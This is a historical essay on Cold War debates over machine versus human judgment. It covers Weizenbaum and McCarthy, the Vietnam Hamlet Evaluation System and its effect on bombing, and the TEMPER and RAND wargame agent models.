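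Samuel's reply that machines have no independent will does succeed against another part of the article. Wiener compared intelligent machines to slaves and argued that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together, since a clever Greek slave must often have dominated a duller Roman master. That comparison depends on the slave having interests that conflict with the master's, and the checkers program had no such interests.

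Some of Wiener's other examples are also weak. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. But the owner could have checked the warehouse during those six months. The argument from speed is much stronger for decisions that are fast and irreversible, such as launching a missile. Even there, designers can slow the process down, as SAGE's did by requiring people at two levels to approve a launch. That helps only if those people have a source of information other than the machine.

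### Deciding and choosing

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, objected on different grounds. In the mid-1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. It looked for key words in what a person typed and turned them into a question or comment, so a remark about the person's mother might produce a request to hear more about the family, though the program understood nothing about either. His secretary had watched him build it, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Some psychiatrists proposed that a computer might treat several hundred patients an hour.

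In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum argued that some tasks should stay with people even if computers could do them. He distinguished deciding, a computation that a programmer can in principle write down, from choosing, which depends on judgment and draws on human qualities such as compassion and wisdom.

A parole board shows the difference between calculation and judgment. It could decide by adding up points for a prisoner's age, record and conduct and releasing everyone who scores above 70. Someone would still have to judge how much risk to the public is justified to spare a prisoner a year in prison, and whether scoring people is a decent way to treat them. In Weizenbaum's view, a machine that set the passing score from past data would only be making another calculation.

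The distinction is less clear than it seems. If choosing means whatever nobody can compute, then computers cannot choose by definition, and the definition does not help us work out which tasks require choice. Weizenbaum's better argument was about experience. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) repeated that he saw no limit to how intelligent a computer might become. But he argued that a computer would learn about the world differently from a person, who has a body and was once a child, so its intelligence would remain alien to some human concerns.

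Weizenbaum also worried about responsibility. In the book he quoted Admiral Thomas Moorer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who complained in 1973 of being a slave to "these damned computers." False reports in the Pentagon's records had concealed the bombing of Cambodia. Officials had arranged the deception, and the computers had only stored and processed what people entered. The case supports Weizenbaum's fear that a machine gives officials something to blame, and Wiener's earlier point that the danger comes from the people who use the machines.

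Weizenbaum thought computers had "merely reinforced and amplified" older pressures toward a mechanical image of human beings, as quoted in *The Limits of Computation*, a study of his ideas.

### McCarthy's reply

John McCarthy, who ran Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory and had given the field its name, reviewed Weizenbaum's book harshly in 1976. In an earlier debate, McCarthy had asked what judges know that people cannot tell a computer, and answered "nothing." Weizenbaum had called the question itself obscene.

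McCarthy agreed that computers should not do things that nobody should do. But if psychotherapy was good and a program could cure patients, he saw nothing wrong with using it. He compared the objection to the old religious opposition to dissecting bodies. He also thought the book's moral language was vague enough to be dangerous, because a priesthood would have to interpret it in each case.

Weizenbaum replied that a cure can do too much harm. Prefrontal lobotomy, an operation that cuts connections in the brain, also "cured" certain mental disorders. He feared that therapy by machine would lead patients to see themselves as mere objects. He answered the charge about a priesthood by saying that people did not need experts to guide them on moral questions.

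McCarthy had the stronger argument about priesthoods. A government cannot reserve some decisions for people unless someone lists those decisions, and officials will disagree about the list. But Weizenbaum had a good answer on therapy. McCarthy's question assumed that all that matters is whether the treatment works, which was what the two men disagreed about.

McCarthy and Weizenbaum also wrote at length about each other's motives. McCarthy attributed the book's views to the politics of the "new left," and Weizenbaum accused him of being preoccupied with power. Other scientists at Stanford were more receptive. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, thought readers could benefit from the challenge to their moral criteria. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg, in a review with the same title, found both "well-reasoned analysis and passionate pleading"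 in the book.

### Rules in place of judgment

In *How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind* (2013), Paul Erickson, Judy Klein, Lorraine Daston and three other historians argued that the change Weizenbaum feared had already taken place among American intellectuals. They described a "Cold War rationality" that flourished at RAND and in several universities. Enlightenment philosophers had thought that reason included judgment, moral reflection and the ability to tell when a rule did not fit. The Cold War theorists tried to reduce reason to rules so explicit that anybody, or a computer, could apply them and get the same answer.

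Daston has used the Rule of Saint Benedict to illustrate an older idea of a rule. The Rule specifies how much monks should eat and drink, but lets the abbot give more to those who are ill or have worked hard. The abbot's discretion is part of the rule. A computer program has no one to exercise such discretion as it runs, so the programmer has to foresee each exception.

The theorists had a serious reason for wanting rules. A frightened or angry leader with nuclear weapons could destroy much of the world, and several theorists trusted a procedure more than such a person. In the early 1960s, the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed that one superpower announce a small concession, carry it out, and wait for the other to respond in kind. It would offer more if the other side reciprocated and resist if the other side took advantage. He wanted the rule to interrupt the cycle of threats that leaders'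 ordinary judgment kept producing.

The thesis is more convincing about theorists than about governments. SAGE, for example, left the decision to attack with people. The historians have shown that influential thinkers redefined rationality, but showing that officials gave up their own judgment as a result takes separate evidence.

### The best case for rules

Defenders of rules can point out that human judgment also has a poor record. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of statistical formulas, on questions such as whether a student would succeed or a parolee would commit another crime. The formulas did about as well or better in all but one. In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 such comparisons and found that experts did clearly better in only 8.

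Part of the reason is that formulas are consistent. An expert may judge the same figures differently on Monday and Friday, whereas a formula gives the same answer each time. Meehl also recognized that a formula can miss a decisive fact. If it predicts that a man will go to the movies tonight because he goes nearly every week, anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should overrule it. But experts who are free to overrule a formula tend to find such exceptions too often.

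Consistency can also be dangerous when a rule is wrong. Suppose nine officers each judge a warning correctly 80 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently. A majority of them will be right about 98 percent of the time. A program that is right 90 percent of the time is more accurate than any one officer, but nine copies of it are still right only 90 percent of the time because they all make the same mistakes. In practice, officers with the same training and screens would also share some mistakes, so their advantage would be smaller.

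Written rules are easier to inspect than personal judgment and harder to bend for a friend. Until 1969, about 4,000 local boards had wide discretion over which American men to draft, and critics accused them of favoring the well connected. That December the government held a lottery. Officials drew capsules containing birth dates from a glass jar and numbered the dates in the order they came out. Men with low numbers were called first. Statisticians soon noticed that the average number was about 201 for January birthdays and 122 for December ones. Workers had added the capsules for the later months last and had not mixed them enough. Officials improved the procedure for the next lottery. Critics would have needed years to find a similar bias in the boards' separate decisions, and might never have found it.

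But the lottery left many deferments in place, including those for college students. The draw treated everyone in it alike, but richer families still had a better chance of keeping their sons out of it. Checking a rule for favoritism therefore means examining who writes the exemptions as well as who applies the rule.

These advantages depend on the rule being simple enough for people to read. Anyone could understand the lottery, but SAGE's program was far too long for that. Weizenbaum devoted a chapter of his book to large programs that nobody fully understood anymore. A learning program may be very hard to inspect even if it is consistent and immune to bribery.

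### What evidence could show

Anyone who says that machines cannot judge should name in advance a task that would count as judgment, so that a single machine performing it would refute the claim. In 1960 some of Wiener's friends expected machines to play master-level chess in 10 to 25 years, and a machine called Belle earned a master's rating in 1983. A critic can reply that chess is only calculation because its rules and goal are fixed. That may be fair, but if the critic says this after every success, evidence can no longer test the claim. A machine's failure at a task is weak evidence that no machine will ever do it. Weizenbaum himself thought it wrong to argue from present ignorance that computers would never do something.

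Evidence can also partly test the claim that machines ought not to judge. Weizenbaum predicted that patients would come to see themselves as objects. Researchers could look for this effect and study whether officials who use a program feel less responsible for the results. If neither harm appeared, his case would be weaker, but someone could still believe that a person facing prison is owed a hearing by another person. Evidence about accuracy cannot refute that belief, but it can show the consequences of acting on it. If a program made fewer mistakes than judges do, keeping the judges would mean that some people went to prison unnecessarily.

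To find out whether machines judge badly, researchers need many similar cases in which a person and a machine decide separately and the right answer becomes known later. They also have to agree on what counts as a good result, or they will repeat the error of the war game. Cold War governments could rarely meet these conditions. No attack came, so nobody could measure how often a warning system would miss one. The American hamlet ratings in Vietnam offered a better opportunity, since officers scored thousands of hamlets every month and other people could visit the same places to check the scores.

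## Whether a score could measure progress in Vietnam

Officers scored South Vietnam's hamlets on forms for the Hamlet Evaluation System, which operated from 1967 to 1973. Robert McNamara, the American secretary of defense, asked for the system in October 1966. He wanted to know whether the rural population was coming under the South Vietnamese government's protection and control, which was the aim of the American policy that officials called pacification. The war had no front line that he could follow on a map, because the Viet Cong, the communist-led insurgents, mostly lived among that population.

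### Cost and effect at the Pentagon

McNamara, a former president of the Ford Motor Company, recruited analysts from RAND who practiced systems analysis, the comparison of policies by explicit, usually numerical, estimates of cost and effect. One of them, the economist Charles Hitch, became the Pentagon's comptroller and introduced the Planning-Programming-Budgeting System in 1961. Until then each service had mostly planned its own forces, and the budget had headings such as personnel and construction. Hitch regrouped spending by purpose. Planners first set out what the forces had to be able to do. They then compared the programs that might do it, projected the costs over several years, and based the budget request on the first year.

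Suppose $2 billion would buy either bombers, with 40 bombs likely to survive a surprise attack, or submarines, with 100 missiles likely to survive. If the purpose is to be able to retaliate, the submarines are much better value. But nobody has to make this comparison when the bombers are in the Air Force's budget and the submarines are in the Navy's.

In August 1965 President Johnson ordered the civilian departments to adopt the system too, and it worked badly there. An agency could count the people it had trained, but estimating how many would have found jobs anyway was much harder, and analysts had no common unit for comparing a job with a healthier child. Many agencies had few analysts, and Congress kept appropriating money under the old budget categories. The Nixon administration dropped the requirement in 1971, although the Pentagon kept its own version.

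Pacification, like job training, was harder to score than missiles. *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2017) lists enemy dead, battalion days on operations and ammunition used among the Army's preferred measures in Vietnam. A commander could do well on all of these while the Viet Cong continued to collect taxes in the villages.

### From the adviser's form to a letter

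The Marines had a more promising measure. Since 1965 they had kept paper records on villages, covering the insurgents' organization, the residents' attitudes and the effects of American aid. *Sensing, Territory, Population*, Belcher's history of the system, explains that McNamara wanted similar records for every hamlet, and that computers now made this practical. South Vietnam had more than 11,000 hamlets, about five to a village. American officials had also lost confidence in what their Vietnamese counterparts told them, especially after the 1963 coup, and hoped American observers would report more reliably.

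Suppose a hamlet had 800 people. Each month the district's senior American adviser, usually an Army officer, graded it on 18 indicators. Nine covered security, such as enemy attacks and the hamlet's defenses, and nine covered development, such as schools, medical care and public works. For each, he chose one of five descriptions, from E (worst) to A (best). He also noted how confident he was and listed problems such as corrupt officials or misconduct by soldiers.

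After the provincial staff had reviewed the form, clerks in Saigon entered it into a computer. An E counted as 1 point and an A as 5, so the total could run from 18 to 90. NARA's *List of Scanned Documentation*, the US National Archives' guide to the surviving files, gives the ranges for the final letter and calls them arbitrary:

- 18 to 26: E
- 27 to 44: D
- 45 to 62: C
- 63 to 80: B
- 81 to 90: A

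Hamlets under Viet Cong control got no grade and went into a separate category.

Suppose the adviser gives the hamlet a D on every security indicator and a B on every development indicator. Its total is 9 × 2 + 9 × 4 = 54, which makes it a C. A hamlet with these grades reversed would also get 54. According to NARA, hamlets with an A, B or C roughly matched the ones that an earlier reporting system had classed as secure. The first hamlet would therefore count toward the secure population despite its D on every security indicator.

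The Pentagon received the data from Saigon and prepared analyses for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, McNamara and the president.

### Asking the villagers

In 1967 the Army hired the Simulmatics Corporation to find out whether the ratings were reliable. Ithiel de Sola Pool, who had helped develop the Crisiscom simulation, directed the work. *Hamlet Evaluation System Study* (Pool, Fowler and colleagues, 1968) distinguished reliability, which is whether different observers give similar ratings, from validity, which is whether the ratings match the facts. Nobody had an independent record of the facts, so the study tested only reliability.

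Teams of American officers and civilian analysts questioned advisers in 40 districts, about 18 percent of the districts that had them. In 28 of these, students from Saigon University separately interviewed 543 residents and 66 officials in 106 hamlets. The analysts turned the interviews into grades on the same scale and also made their own grades, choosing among the answers as they thought an adviser would. They then calculated how closely each set of grades correlated with the adviser's:

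| Source of the other rating | All indicators | Security | Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamlet chiefs | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| The study's analysts | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| Residents | 0.07 | too little data | too little data |

A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of grades rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means no such relationship. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one set that the other accounts for, which is 28 percent for the security grades and about half of 1 percent for the residents' overall grades. Advisers' and residents' grades were within one letter of each other in 69 percent of hamlets, but chance alone would have put them that close in 67 percent.

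Pool and colleagues nevertheless judged the system "basically sound" from the national level down to the district, and reasonably reliable for trends in security, but not reliable enough to assess particular indicators in a single hamlet. They argued reasonably that the correlations understated the system's accuracy because the comparison ratings also contained errors. The students also could not safely visit the worst hamlets. Leaving these out narrows the range of conditions, which usually lowers a correlation, but it also means that the study did not test the ratings of the most dangerous places.

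By the analysts' standard, the advisers' average ratings were more than one letter too optimistic in 7 of the 28 districts and too pessimistic in 1. The advisers and analysts disagreed mainly about development. The researchers argued that these discrepancies did not cast doubt on trends, since a constant error cancels out when one month is subtracted from another. But a single round of interviews could not show whether the error was constant.

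The interviews with advisers help explain the disagreement. An adviser with 50 hamlets had to give 900 grades. Advisers spent an average of about 12 hours on each monthly report, which would leave that adviser about 49 seconds per grade, though many grades stayed the same from month to month. Fewer than half of the advisers had any training in Vietnamese. In 70 percent of districts, advisers said their only sources besides themselves were Vietnamese, so the system was less independent of local officials than McNamara had hoped.

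Many advisers also found the instructions confusing. One indicator depended on how long enemy forces would take to reach a hamlet, and advisers did not know whether to assume travel on foot or by motorized boat. Some gave hamlets an E for medical care because the worksheet mentioned only visiting medical teams, even though a government clinic was a short ride away. The separate guidelines allowed a higher grade in such cases, but the advisers had not read them carefully.

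### Grading one's own district

An adviser's job was to help improve his district, so when he graded it he was partly grading his own work. The officials who reviewed his form at the province also wrote the reports that affected his career. In 1976 the psychologist Donald Campbell described the general problem, which Soviet factory managers had known for decades: the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it.

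Pool and colleagues looked for such pressure and found little. Only 1 of the 40 advisers said that his superior's expected reaction affected his ratings. Two said that a Vietnamese district chief had pressed them, unsuccessfully, to change a rating. Province-level officials all denied using the scores to judge advisers. Pool and colleagues also found no steady rise in ratings over an officer's tour and concluded that advisers were not inflating them.

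This evidence is useful but has two weaknesses. The advisers spoke anonymously, but any who had been dishonest would have had to admit it to an Army team. The interviews also took place in the system's first year, when few people in the field used the scores for anything. Pool and colleagues warned that superiors might start judging advisers by the scores as these became more prominent, and that demands for better reporting could sound like "a call to show progress." In late 1967, American officials were telling reporters that about two-thirds of the population lived in relatively secure places.

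David Donovan, a former adviser, wrote in his memoir *Once a Warrior King* (1985) that overworked officers rushed the forms or left them to subordinates, and raised their answers over time to feign progress. Dell and Querubin doubt that his experience was typical and point out that scores tended to fall over the period they studied. But falling scores do not rule out inflated answers, because conditions may have worsened faster than the scores did.

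The body count, the Army's tally of enemy dead, did more harm than inflated hamlet grades because pressure to raise it could change what soldiers did as well as what planners believed. An officer who wanted a higher count could make one up, but he could also have his troops kill more people and report the civilians among them as Viet Cong. In 1970 the Army's general counsel examined whether the count had encouraged soldiers to break the rules on when they could open fire. He found "a certain inescapable logic" in the accusation, as Dell and Querubin recount.

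The managers of the pacification program defended their numbers. Robert Komer, who directed the program in 1967 and 1968, wrote in 1970 that Vietnam was the "least solidly analyzed conflict in living memory" and that academics might have to make full use of the hamlet data. Alain Enthoven, who had headed the Pentagon's systems analysis office, argued that the war had suffered from too little analysis. They could also point out that the share of the population rated secure fell by several points after the Tet Offensive of early 1968, when the Viet Cong and North Vietnamese attacked towns across the country. That fall is hard to explain if advisers could report only progress.

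Komer's complaint is reasonable, but it doesn't excuse the officials who relied on the letter grades during the war. If the data needed years of academic study to interpret, those officials should have been more cautious about quoting the totals to reporters.

### The Bayesian processor

The managers' most practical response to criticism was to take the grading away from the advisers. In the revised system, which began a trial in July 1969, advisers answered 169 factual questions, some monthly and some quarterly. An adviser might report whether the enemy had attacked a hamlet, but a computer calculated how much that affected the score, using the same rules everywhere. The military kept the weights secret, so an adviser could guess that fewer attacks would improve the score but could not work out exactly how much.

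The program divided most of the questions among 19 submodels, on subjects such as enemy military presence, law enforcement, public health and land tenure. In each submodel it first treated the five classes, A to E, as equally likely, then used Bayes's rule to revise these probabilities after each answer. Cyberstride later did something similar with factory figures in Chile.

In an invented submodel with two questions, the adviser reports that the enemy attacked the hamlet this month and that government forces patrolled it at night. The program has a table of how likely each answer would be in each class of hamlet, and uses it to update the probability that the hamlet belongs to each class.

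| Class and points | Chance of an attack | Probability after the first answer | Chance of night patrols | Probability after both answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (5) | 10% | 5% | 90% | 8.6% |
| B (4) | 20% | 10% | 70% | 13.3% |
| C (3) | 40% | 20% | 60% | 22.9% |
| D (2) | 60% | 30% | 50% | 28.6% |
| E (1) | 70% | 35% | 40% | 26.7% |

The attack makes the lower classes more likely, and the patrols partly offset this. The program then multiplies each class's probability by its points and adds the results, which gives an average of 2.49. It rounds this to 2, a D.

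If the table had put the chance of night patrols in a B hamlet at 78 percent instead of 70, the same answers would give 2.51, which rounds to 3, a C. The hamlet would move up a letter without any change in its conditions.

The program next combined the rounded scores two or three at a time. When it combined two, it averaged them and rounded down. If the invented hamlet scored 3 on another submodel, its 2.49, rounded to 2, would give a combined score of 2, while a 2.51, rounded to 3, would give 3. The small difference could therefore affect later steps. Planners received only the final whole-number score for each hamlet, and the computer did not save the unrounded figures.

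The tables were partly guesswork. To fill in one submodel, the designers surveyed field officers, telling them they had been selected to help design "a Bayesian processor." The officers' estimates varied widely. Dell and Querubin (2016), in an earlier draft of *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, add that the probabilities often did not sum to one, and that the system's architect, John Penquite, concluded about Vietnam: "There are no experts." The designers discarded the most extreme estimates and averaged the rest. The consulting firm ran out of time before it had considered how to combine the submodels, so the rules for combining them were put together in a hurry.

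In 1971 the Pentagon changed the scoring to give political factors more weight. This may well have been sensible, but it meant that a hamlet's letter grade could change because officials had redefined progress.

The revision made the ratings more consistent, but it also gave guesses from a survey the appearance of an objective calculation.

### Bombing on either side of a threshold

Air Force planners used the printed score as one of several factors in choosing where to bomb. Dell and Querubin learned this from Project CHECO, a series of Air Force histories unrelated to the Chilean economic simulator of the same name. More than half of the air attacks in South Vietnam were not responses to fresh intelligence, and commanders planned most of them in advance.

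It is hard to learn what bombing does by comparing bombed hamlets with others, because planners tended to bomb places where the insurgents were already strong. Comparing hamlets on either side of a rounding threshold avoids this problem. Hamlets at 2.49 and 2.51 should be nearly the same on average, but planners saw different letters for them. If the hamlets just below a threshold later did worse, bombing could be the reason.

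Dell and Querubin found the probability tables in uncatalogued papers at Fort McNair in Washington and the advisers' answers on old computer tapes, and used both to recalculate the unrounded scores. In the quarter after scoring, the share of months with air or artillery strikes near homes, which averaged 28 percent, was 5.4 percentage points higher just below a threshold than just above it. From then until the Americans withdrew, the difference averaged 4.4 points. Scores from the 1969 trial, which planners never received, made no difference to later bombing. This is strong evidence that the printed letter grade affected where the bombs fell.

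To estimate what bombing did, the economists in effect divided the difference in later outcomes by the difference in bombing. For example, they sorted hamlets into a more secure and a less secure group. Going from strikes in no months to strikes in every month would lower the probability of being in the secure group by 0.64. The average hamlet had strikes in 26 percent of months, so going from none to the average lowers it by 0.64 × 0.26, or about 17 percentage points. Their other estimates, also for going from no bombing to the average, include:

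| Outcome | Change in percentage points | Sample average |
|---|---|---|
| Village has an active Viet Cong guerrilla squad | +27 | 38% |
| Armed Viet Cong are present in the hamlet | +15 | 19% |
| Viet Cong attack local forces, officials or civilians | +9 | 16% |
| Local government regularly collects taxes | −25 | 70% |
| Village committee has all its posts filled | −21 | 84% |
| Residents take part in civic organizations | −13 | 29% |

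The first figure is especially informative because these squads were made up of locals. If bombing had only moved outside fighters from place to place, the village's own squad would probably not have become more active. Strategists had also predicted that bombing would drive rural people into cities, where the government could control them more easily, but the study found no clear effect on population.

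The direction of these results is more certain than their size. The estimated effect on security is 17 points, but its standard error implies a range of roughly 4 to 29. Hamlets on the two sides of a threshold differed by only 4.4 points of bombing, so an estimate for a 26-point difference assumes that the effect keeps growing at the same rate. Some estimates also lost statistical significance with more flexible curves fitted to the data.

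The results apply to hamlets that planners bombed because of a slightly lower score. They do not show what happened when planners had good intelligence about a particular target. The design also assumes that the score affected hamlets only through bombing. Dell and Querubin checked for immediate changes in ground operations, naval attacks and local militias and found none, which makes other explanations less likely.

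Most of the outcome data come from the advisers' own questionnaires. If advisers in bombed districts exaggerated enemy activity to justify the strikes, bombing would look more harmful than it was. But the economists found similar patterns in military records and in surveys by Vietnamese interviewers, although the surveys covered far fewer hamlets.

### Quiet hamlets

The political scientists Stathis Kalyvas and Matthew Kocher tested the data another way, by checking whether it fit a theory its collectors had not had in mind. Kalyvas had argued that killing selected opponents requires informers. People are unlikely to inform for a side that cannot protect them, so insurgents should do little of this killing where control is evenly divided. Where insurgents have full control, few opponents are left to kill. Selective killing should therefore be most common where insurgents are dominant but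 lack full control.

In *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam* (2009), Kalyvas and Kocher found from the hamlet data that the insurgents used selective violence mainly in places they mostly controlled, and that American and South Vietnamese forces used indiscriminate violence mainly in the areas the insurgents dominated most. The most contested areas had less violence of either kind.

If advisers had filled in the forms more or less at random, this pattern would be very unlikely to appear, so it is good evidence against critics' claim that the data are worthless. It is weaker evidence that any particular rating was right, because a real pattern can appear across thousands of hamlets even when many individual entries are wrong. The measures of control and violence also came from the same reporting system, so an adviser's general impression of a place could have influenced both.

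The finding also means the score could mislead, because the original form and the revised questionnaire both treated enemy attacks as evidence of poor security. A hamlet could be quiet because neither side had enough informers to find its opponents. An officer who saw that attacks had stopped might think the government was winning there when control was evenly divided.

### Acting on a letter

The historian Gregory Daddis criticized the Army's use of statistics in Vietnam. As Dell and Querubin summarize him, the main failing was that officials relied on summary figures without carefully working out what these implied about their policies. He did not blame the people who collected the data. The evidence mostly supports him. The security ratings contained real information, and averaging made them more useful. If an adviser is typically wrong by one letter and the errors are independent, the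 average for 100 hamlets will typically be wrong by only a tenth of a letter. Averaging does not reduce errors that advisers share, such as their optimism about schools and clinics.

Bombing planners had to choose individual hamlets, and the score was least reliable at that level. They also treated the score as a reason to act, although it included no estimate of what a strike would accomplish. A hamlet graded D might have needed more police, a better village chief or an end to the shelling, and the grade didn't show which.

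Dell and Querubin found that bombing made a hamlet less secure, which lowered its next score and made further bombing more likely. The lower score was correct in such a case, because security had deteriorated. But a planner who saw only the new score could not tell that earlier strikes were partly responsible, and might take the low score as a reason to bomb the hamlet again.

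## Whether a program could stand in for an opponent in a wargame

American planners preparing for war with the Soviet Union needed to judge what Soviet leaders would do in a war that had never started. They could not check this judgment by observation, as someone who doubted a hamlet's score could by visiting the hamlet. They studied the question partly through wargames, in which players represent the opposing governments, choose moves and see what follows. Either an expert on the Soviet Union or a program could make the Soviet moves.

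### The split at RAND

*Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history of RAND's political games, describes "immense contestation" in the early 1950s between RAND's mathematicians and social scientists over how to study the effect of nuclear weapons on international politics. The mathematicians preferred models that gave each side numerical resources and payoffs. The social scientists thought such models left out most of what diplomats and leaders do. Between 1954 and 1956 they ran the Cold War Game, in which specialists on various countries played those countries' governments. Players could try any move within their government's power, and referees ruled on what was feasible and introduced unexpected events.

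If the American team offers to withdraw its troops from West Germany in exchange for a Soviet withdrawal from East Germany, the Soviet players can reject the offer in public and explore it in private. A numerical model can handle the offer only if its designer has already listed it as a move and decided how much each side values it. But a model can play the same crisis a thousand times. The human game took up a lot of experts' time, and the same players could not replay it with one fact changed, because they remembered the first round.

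### TEMPER's 39 nation-groups

In 1965 the defense company Raytheon completed TEMPER, a program that played every government in the world. *TEMPER Volume V. Operations Manual* (1965) gives the full name as Technological, Economic, Military and Political Evaluation Routine. The Pentagon's Joint War Games Agency wanted the program for studying the Cold War up to the point of general nuclear war.

Raytheon's *TEMPER Volume II The Theory of the Model* (1965) explains how the program combined 117 nations into at most 39 "nation-groups" in 13 regions. Each region had room for one Western, one Eastern and one neutral group. In the sample arrangement, the United States and Canada were one group, and China and Mongolia were another. A group could fight only inside its own region, although it could ship forces to friendly groups elsewhere. The program started with data describing the world on January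 1, 1961, and moved forward a week at a time for up to ten years.

The central assumption was that each group has an ideal world in mind and acts to narrow the gap between that ideal and the world it perceives. Each week the program went through roughly these steps:

- It calculated how threatened each group felt, from the balance of forces and the military activity of its rivals. The threat rose fastest when a rival seemed close to war.
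- It delayed and distorted what each group knew about the others. Hostile groups tended to overestimate each other's forces.
- It worked out the results of any battles and moved troops and ships.
- It compared what each group wanted, such as land or a better ratio of forces, with what it had. It then looked for bargains that would ease the problems of both East and West.
- If a group's problem with a rival was growing quickly enough, the program declared a crisis and decided whether the group would escalate, back down or do neither.

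Other routines handled trade every quarter and budgets every year.

Some of the program's assumptions were doubtful. In the program, a war ended when both sides found that their losses exceeded their gains, which leaves out leaders who keep fighting a losing war to protect their reputations. The program also treated each group's population as united and did not directly include subversion, although its sample arrangement of countries was meant to emphasize conflict in Southeast Asia. Raytheon dated the volume August 25, 1965, when American troops were arriving in South Vietnam to fight an insurgency in which subversion was central.

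Raytheon also warned that unless users set up the map and the relationships carefully, "unrealistic events begin to occur" and the simulation becomes less valid as time passes. It admitted that the players' handbook was far from finished, because the team had run out of time and money and had little experience of gaming.

### How an assumption becomes a result

An example much simpler than TEMPER shows why such a program is hard to learn from. Two blocs start with 100 units of force each. Each wants 10 more units than the other has, and each turn it closes half the gap between the force it has and the force it wants. On the first turn each bloc wants 110, so it adds 5. Both now have 105 and want 115, so they add 5 again, and they keep adding 5 every turn indefinitely.

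An analyst who ran this program a thousand times would see a thousand arms races. That would be no evidence that arms races are inevitable, because the programmer gave the blocs two wishes that cannot both come true. Other wishes lead to other results:

| What A wants | What B wants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A lead of 10 | A lead of 10 | Both grow by 5 every turn |
| A lead of 10 | Equality | Both keep growing, soon by 2.5 every turn |
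| Equality | Equality | Both stay at 100 |
| A lead of 10 | To be 10 behind | A settles at 105 and B at 95 |

In general, the race never ends if the two desired leads add up to more than zero. This is easy to see in a program with one formula, but TEMPER had hundreds, including desired power ratios for the leaders of the two blocs. Budgets and bargains could limit TEMPER's arms races, so they did not have to be endless. But a user who saw an endless race would have had trouble telling whether it reflected the Cold War or a number that someone at Raytheon had entered.

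### Putting people back in

The Joint War Games Agency asked Ithiel de Sola Pool, who later tested the hamlet ratings, to evaluate TEMPER. In *TEMPER as a Model of International Relations*, Pool, White and colleagues (1966) examined whether the model's main assumptions had scientific support and were relevant to crises and American decisions. They recommended correcting errors and eliminating, combining or simplifying some routines. They also found strengths in the design and called TEMPER "potentially a powerful device".

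Their most radical recommendation was to break TEMPER up into partial models that people would use while analyzing a crisis, which meant giving up the idea of a program that played every side by itself. Time-sharing, which let several people use one computer at once and get quick answers, had recently made this kind of use practical. An analyst could then use a model to calculate how long it would take to ship a division to Asia, and use personal judgment about whether the president would send it. This division of labor seems right, since shipping times are much easier to check than a president's intentions.

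The political scientist Stuart Bremer got a similarly mixed result when he used programs in place of the human players in another simulation of world politics. Bremer (1971) found that the simulated countries resembled real ones more closely if one period of the game stood for a decade. He concluded that the model was better suited to long trends than to short-term changes. Such a model is of little use to an official who needs to know what Moscow will do next week. Being able to choose the time scale also made the model easier to fit to the facts, and with enough such choices a designer can make even a poor model fit almost anything.

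### Red, Blue and Scenario Agents

In the 1980s the Pentagon paid RAND to combine the two traditions that had divided it thirty years earlier. *The RAND Strategy Assessment Center* (Davis and Winnefeld, 1983) described a wargame in which programs replaced the human teams and a separate model calculated what happened to the forces. The Red Agent made the Soviet decisions, the Blue Agent made the American ones, and the Scenario Agent played the other countries. *The Rand Strategy Assessment System's Green Agent Model of Third-Country Behavior* (Shlapak, Schwabe and colleagues, 1986) documented a later version of the Scenario Agent, renamed the Green Agent. By then the KGB was running a computer model of the overall balance of power.

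The agents were rule-based models arranged like a chain of command, from the national leadership down to theater commanders. Schwabe (1985) explained in *Knowledge engineering for Rand Strategy Assessment Center military command level models* that people could read the rules and the computer could run the same text as a program. An invented example is "If NATO has used nuclear weapons and our advance is more than 100 kilometers short of its objective, then prepare a limited nuclear reply." RAND's staff also wrote branching plans, which RAND called "analytic war plans," that set the range of strategies the Red and Blue Agents could choose from.

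Experts disagreed about what Soviet leaders were like, so RAND wrote more than one version of them. It called the alternative Soviet leaderships Ivan and the American ones Sam. One Ivan might be willing to take large risks, another cautious and worried about American strength. Analysts could play the same crisis with each and see how much the difference mattered.

An agent could also run a game within the game to see where a plan might lead, using an image of its opponent that could be wrong. Suppose Sam is losing a conventional battle in Germany and considers a single nuclear strike as a warning. In Sam's inner game, a cautious Ivan halts his army, so Sam strikes. But the Ivan in the main game is the risk-taker, and he replies with ten strikes. Every rule worked as intended, but Sam's misjudgment of Ivan led to disaster. Analysts could set up this kind of mistake in order to study it, which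 is much harder with human players, who may not misjudge the enemy in the way an experiment requires.

### The builders' case and their cautions

Speed mattered because a few uncertain assumptions can produce many different games. Suppose analysts are unsure about eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether France will fight or whether the Soviet attack will come as a surprise. Their answers can combine in 256 ways. A human team that played one game a week would need almost five years to try them all, while a program that took an hour per game would need about 11 days.

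A program could also replay a game with only one assumption changed. Because its rules were written down, critics could find the one they disliked. Levin and Builder (1982) wrote in *New Methods for Strategic Analysis* that machine players make the reasons for their actions explicit and reproducible, so others can debate them. This was probably RAND's best argument for machine players. A retired general playing the Soviet leader might be right, but his colleagues could not inspect his reasons line by line.

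Paul Davis, who directed the center, was enthusiastic about what his team learned from writing the rules. In *Some Lessons Learned from Building Red Agents*, Davis (1989) gave the example of flexible response, NATO's policy of meeting a Soviet attack with conventional forces first and nuclear weapons if necessary. He argued that the rigor of modeling this policy could change people's basic ideas about how wars escalate and de-escalate. He also found that Soviet strategy made a critical difference to the results of simulated wars in central Europe, although most combat simulations buried it in their data. Neither finding requires the Red Agent to predict anything, and it is useful to discover that a conclusion depends on an assumption nobody had discussed.

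The builders were careful about what they promised. RAND described the models of national leaders as "generators of plausible scenarios," but also suggested using them as decision aids or as stand-ins for human players. In *The Role of Automated War Gaming in Strategic Analysis*, Bennett and Davis (1984) reported that learning to use people and machines together effectively was very challenging.

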